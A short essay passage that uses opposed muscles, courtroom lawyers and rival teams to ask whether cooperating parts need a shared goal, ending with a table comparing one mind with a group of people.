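Muscles often work together by pulling in opposite directions. The biceps bends the elbow and the triceps straightens it, and together they can hold a full cup steady. They can do this even if we assign the biceps a utility that rises as the arm bends and the triceps the negative of that utility, so that any movement that raises one utility lowers the other.

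*Alignment via opposed values* describes how the opposing muscle slows a movement and makes it smoother, a skill that infants have to learn. Opposed muscles can also make a joint stiffer. Suppose the two muscles have equal leverage. If each pulls with a force of 10, the forces cancel and the elbow stays still. If each pulls with a force of 50, it also stays still, but a knock will move it less. The tension is useful even though the forces cancel, whereas opposite utilities that cancel in a weighted sum leave nothing to guide a choice.

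The opposition between the muscles is part of the body's design, and the aim of holding the cup belongs to the person. *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines* describes one standard arrangement, in which a high-level controller sets goals for the systems below it while prioritizing its own. The triceps doesn't have to share that goal, because it contracts when nerves stimulate it and doesn't choose between alternatives. We therefore can't conclude from the muscles either that exact opponents can cooperate or that the muscles must share a hidden goal.

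The same essay compares muscles with prosecutors and defence lawyers, and with rival basketball teams. It argues that opposed agents can coordinate if they agree on abstract conditions, as both teams agree about which spots on the floor are best for scoring. This is plausible for the teams but not for muscles, which don't agree on anything. Likewise, a trial can serve justice even if neither lawyer cares about justice. But lawyers and chess players, unlike muscles, need a reason to take part.

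### One mind compared with a group

*The Mind as an Operating System* (2026) argues that for an agent to act coherently, its parts must be governed but need not be united. If so, a mind, like a country, might not need a shared utility function. By the strict definition, cooperation still requires common ground in both a mind and a group of people, at least when the parties agree about the facts. But the two differ in how much they can do without the cooperation of their parts or members.

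| | One mind | A group | Is common ground more or less necessary in a mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | A part can't leave. The losing side of a conflict stays in the same body. | Members can often leave if they would do better alone. | Less. A mind can keep a part that gains nothing from belonging to it. |
| Control of action | Whichever part prevails can usually direct the whole body. | Each member controls their own body and can refuse to help. | Less, as the enraged man shows. It becomes more necessary if control is divided, as it is when each hand can undo the other's work. |
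| Access to each other's thoughts | Parts can draw on the same memories and skills, though Minsky's managers see only summaries. | Members can lie or keep silent. | Less. One part can use what another has learned without its consent. |
| Power to alter each other | A part can weaken a rival or change what it wants, as when Bob stops caring about his family's approval. | Members can persuade or threaten each other, but can rarely rewrite each other's values. | Less at the start, because one part can create agreement or remove the opposition. |
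| Outside enforcement | No court hears one part's complaint against another. A person can get outside help only by arranging it as a whole, as Ulysses did. | Courts, employers and neighbours can punish members who break an agreement. | More. A bargain between parts lasts only while each still has its own reason to keep it. |
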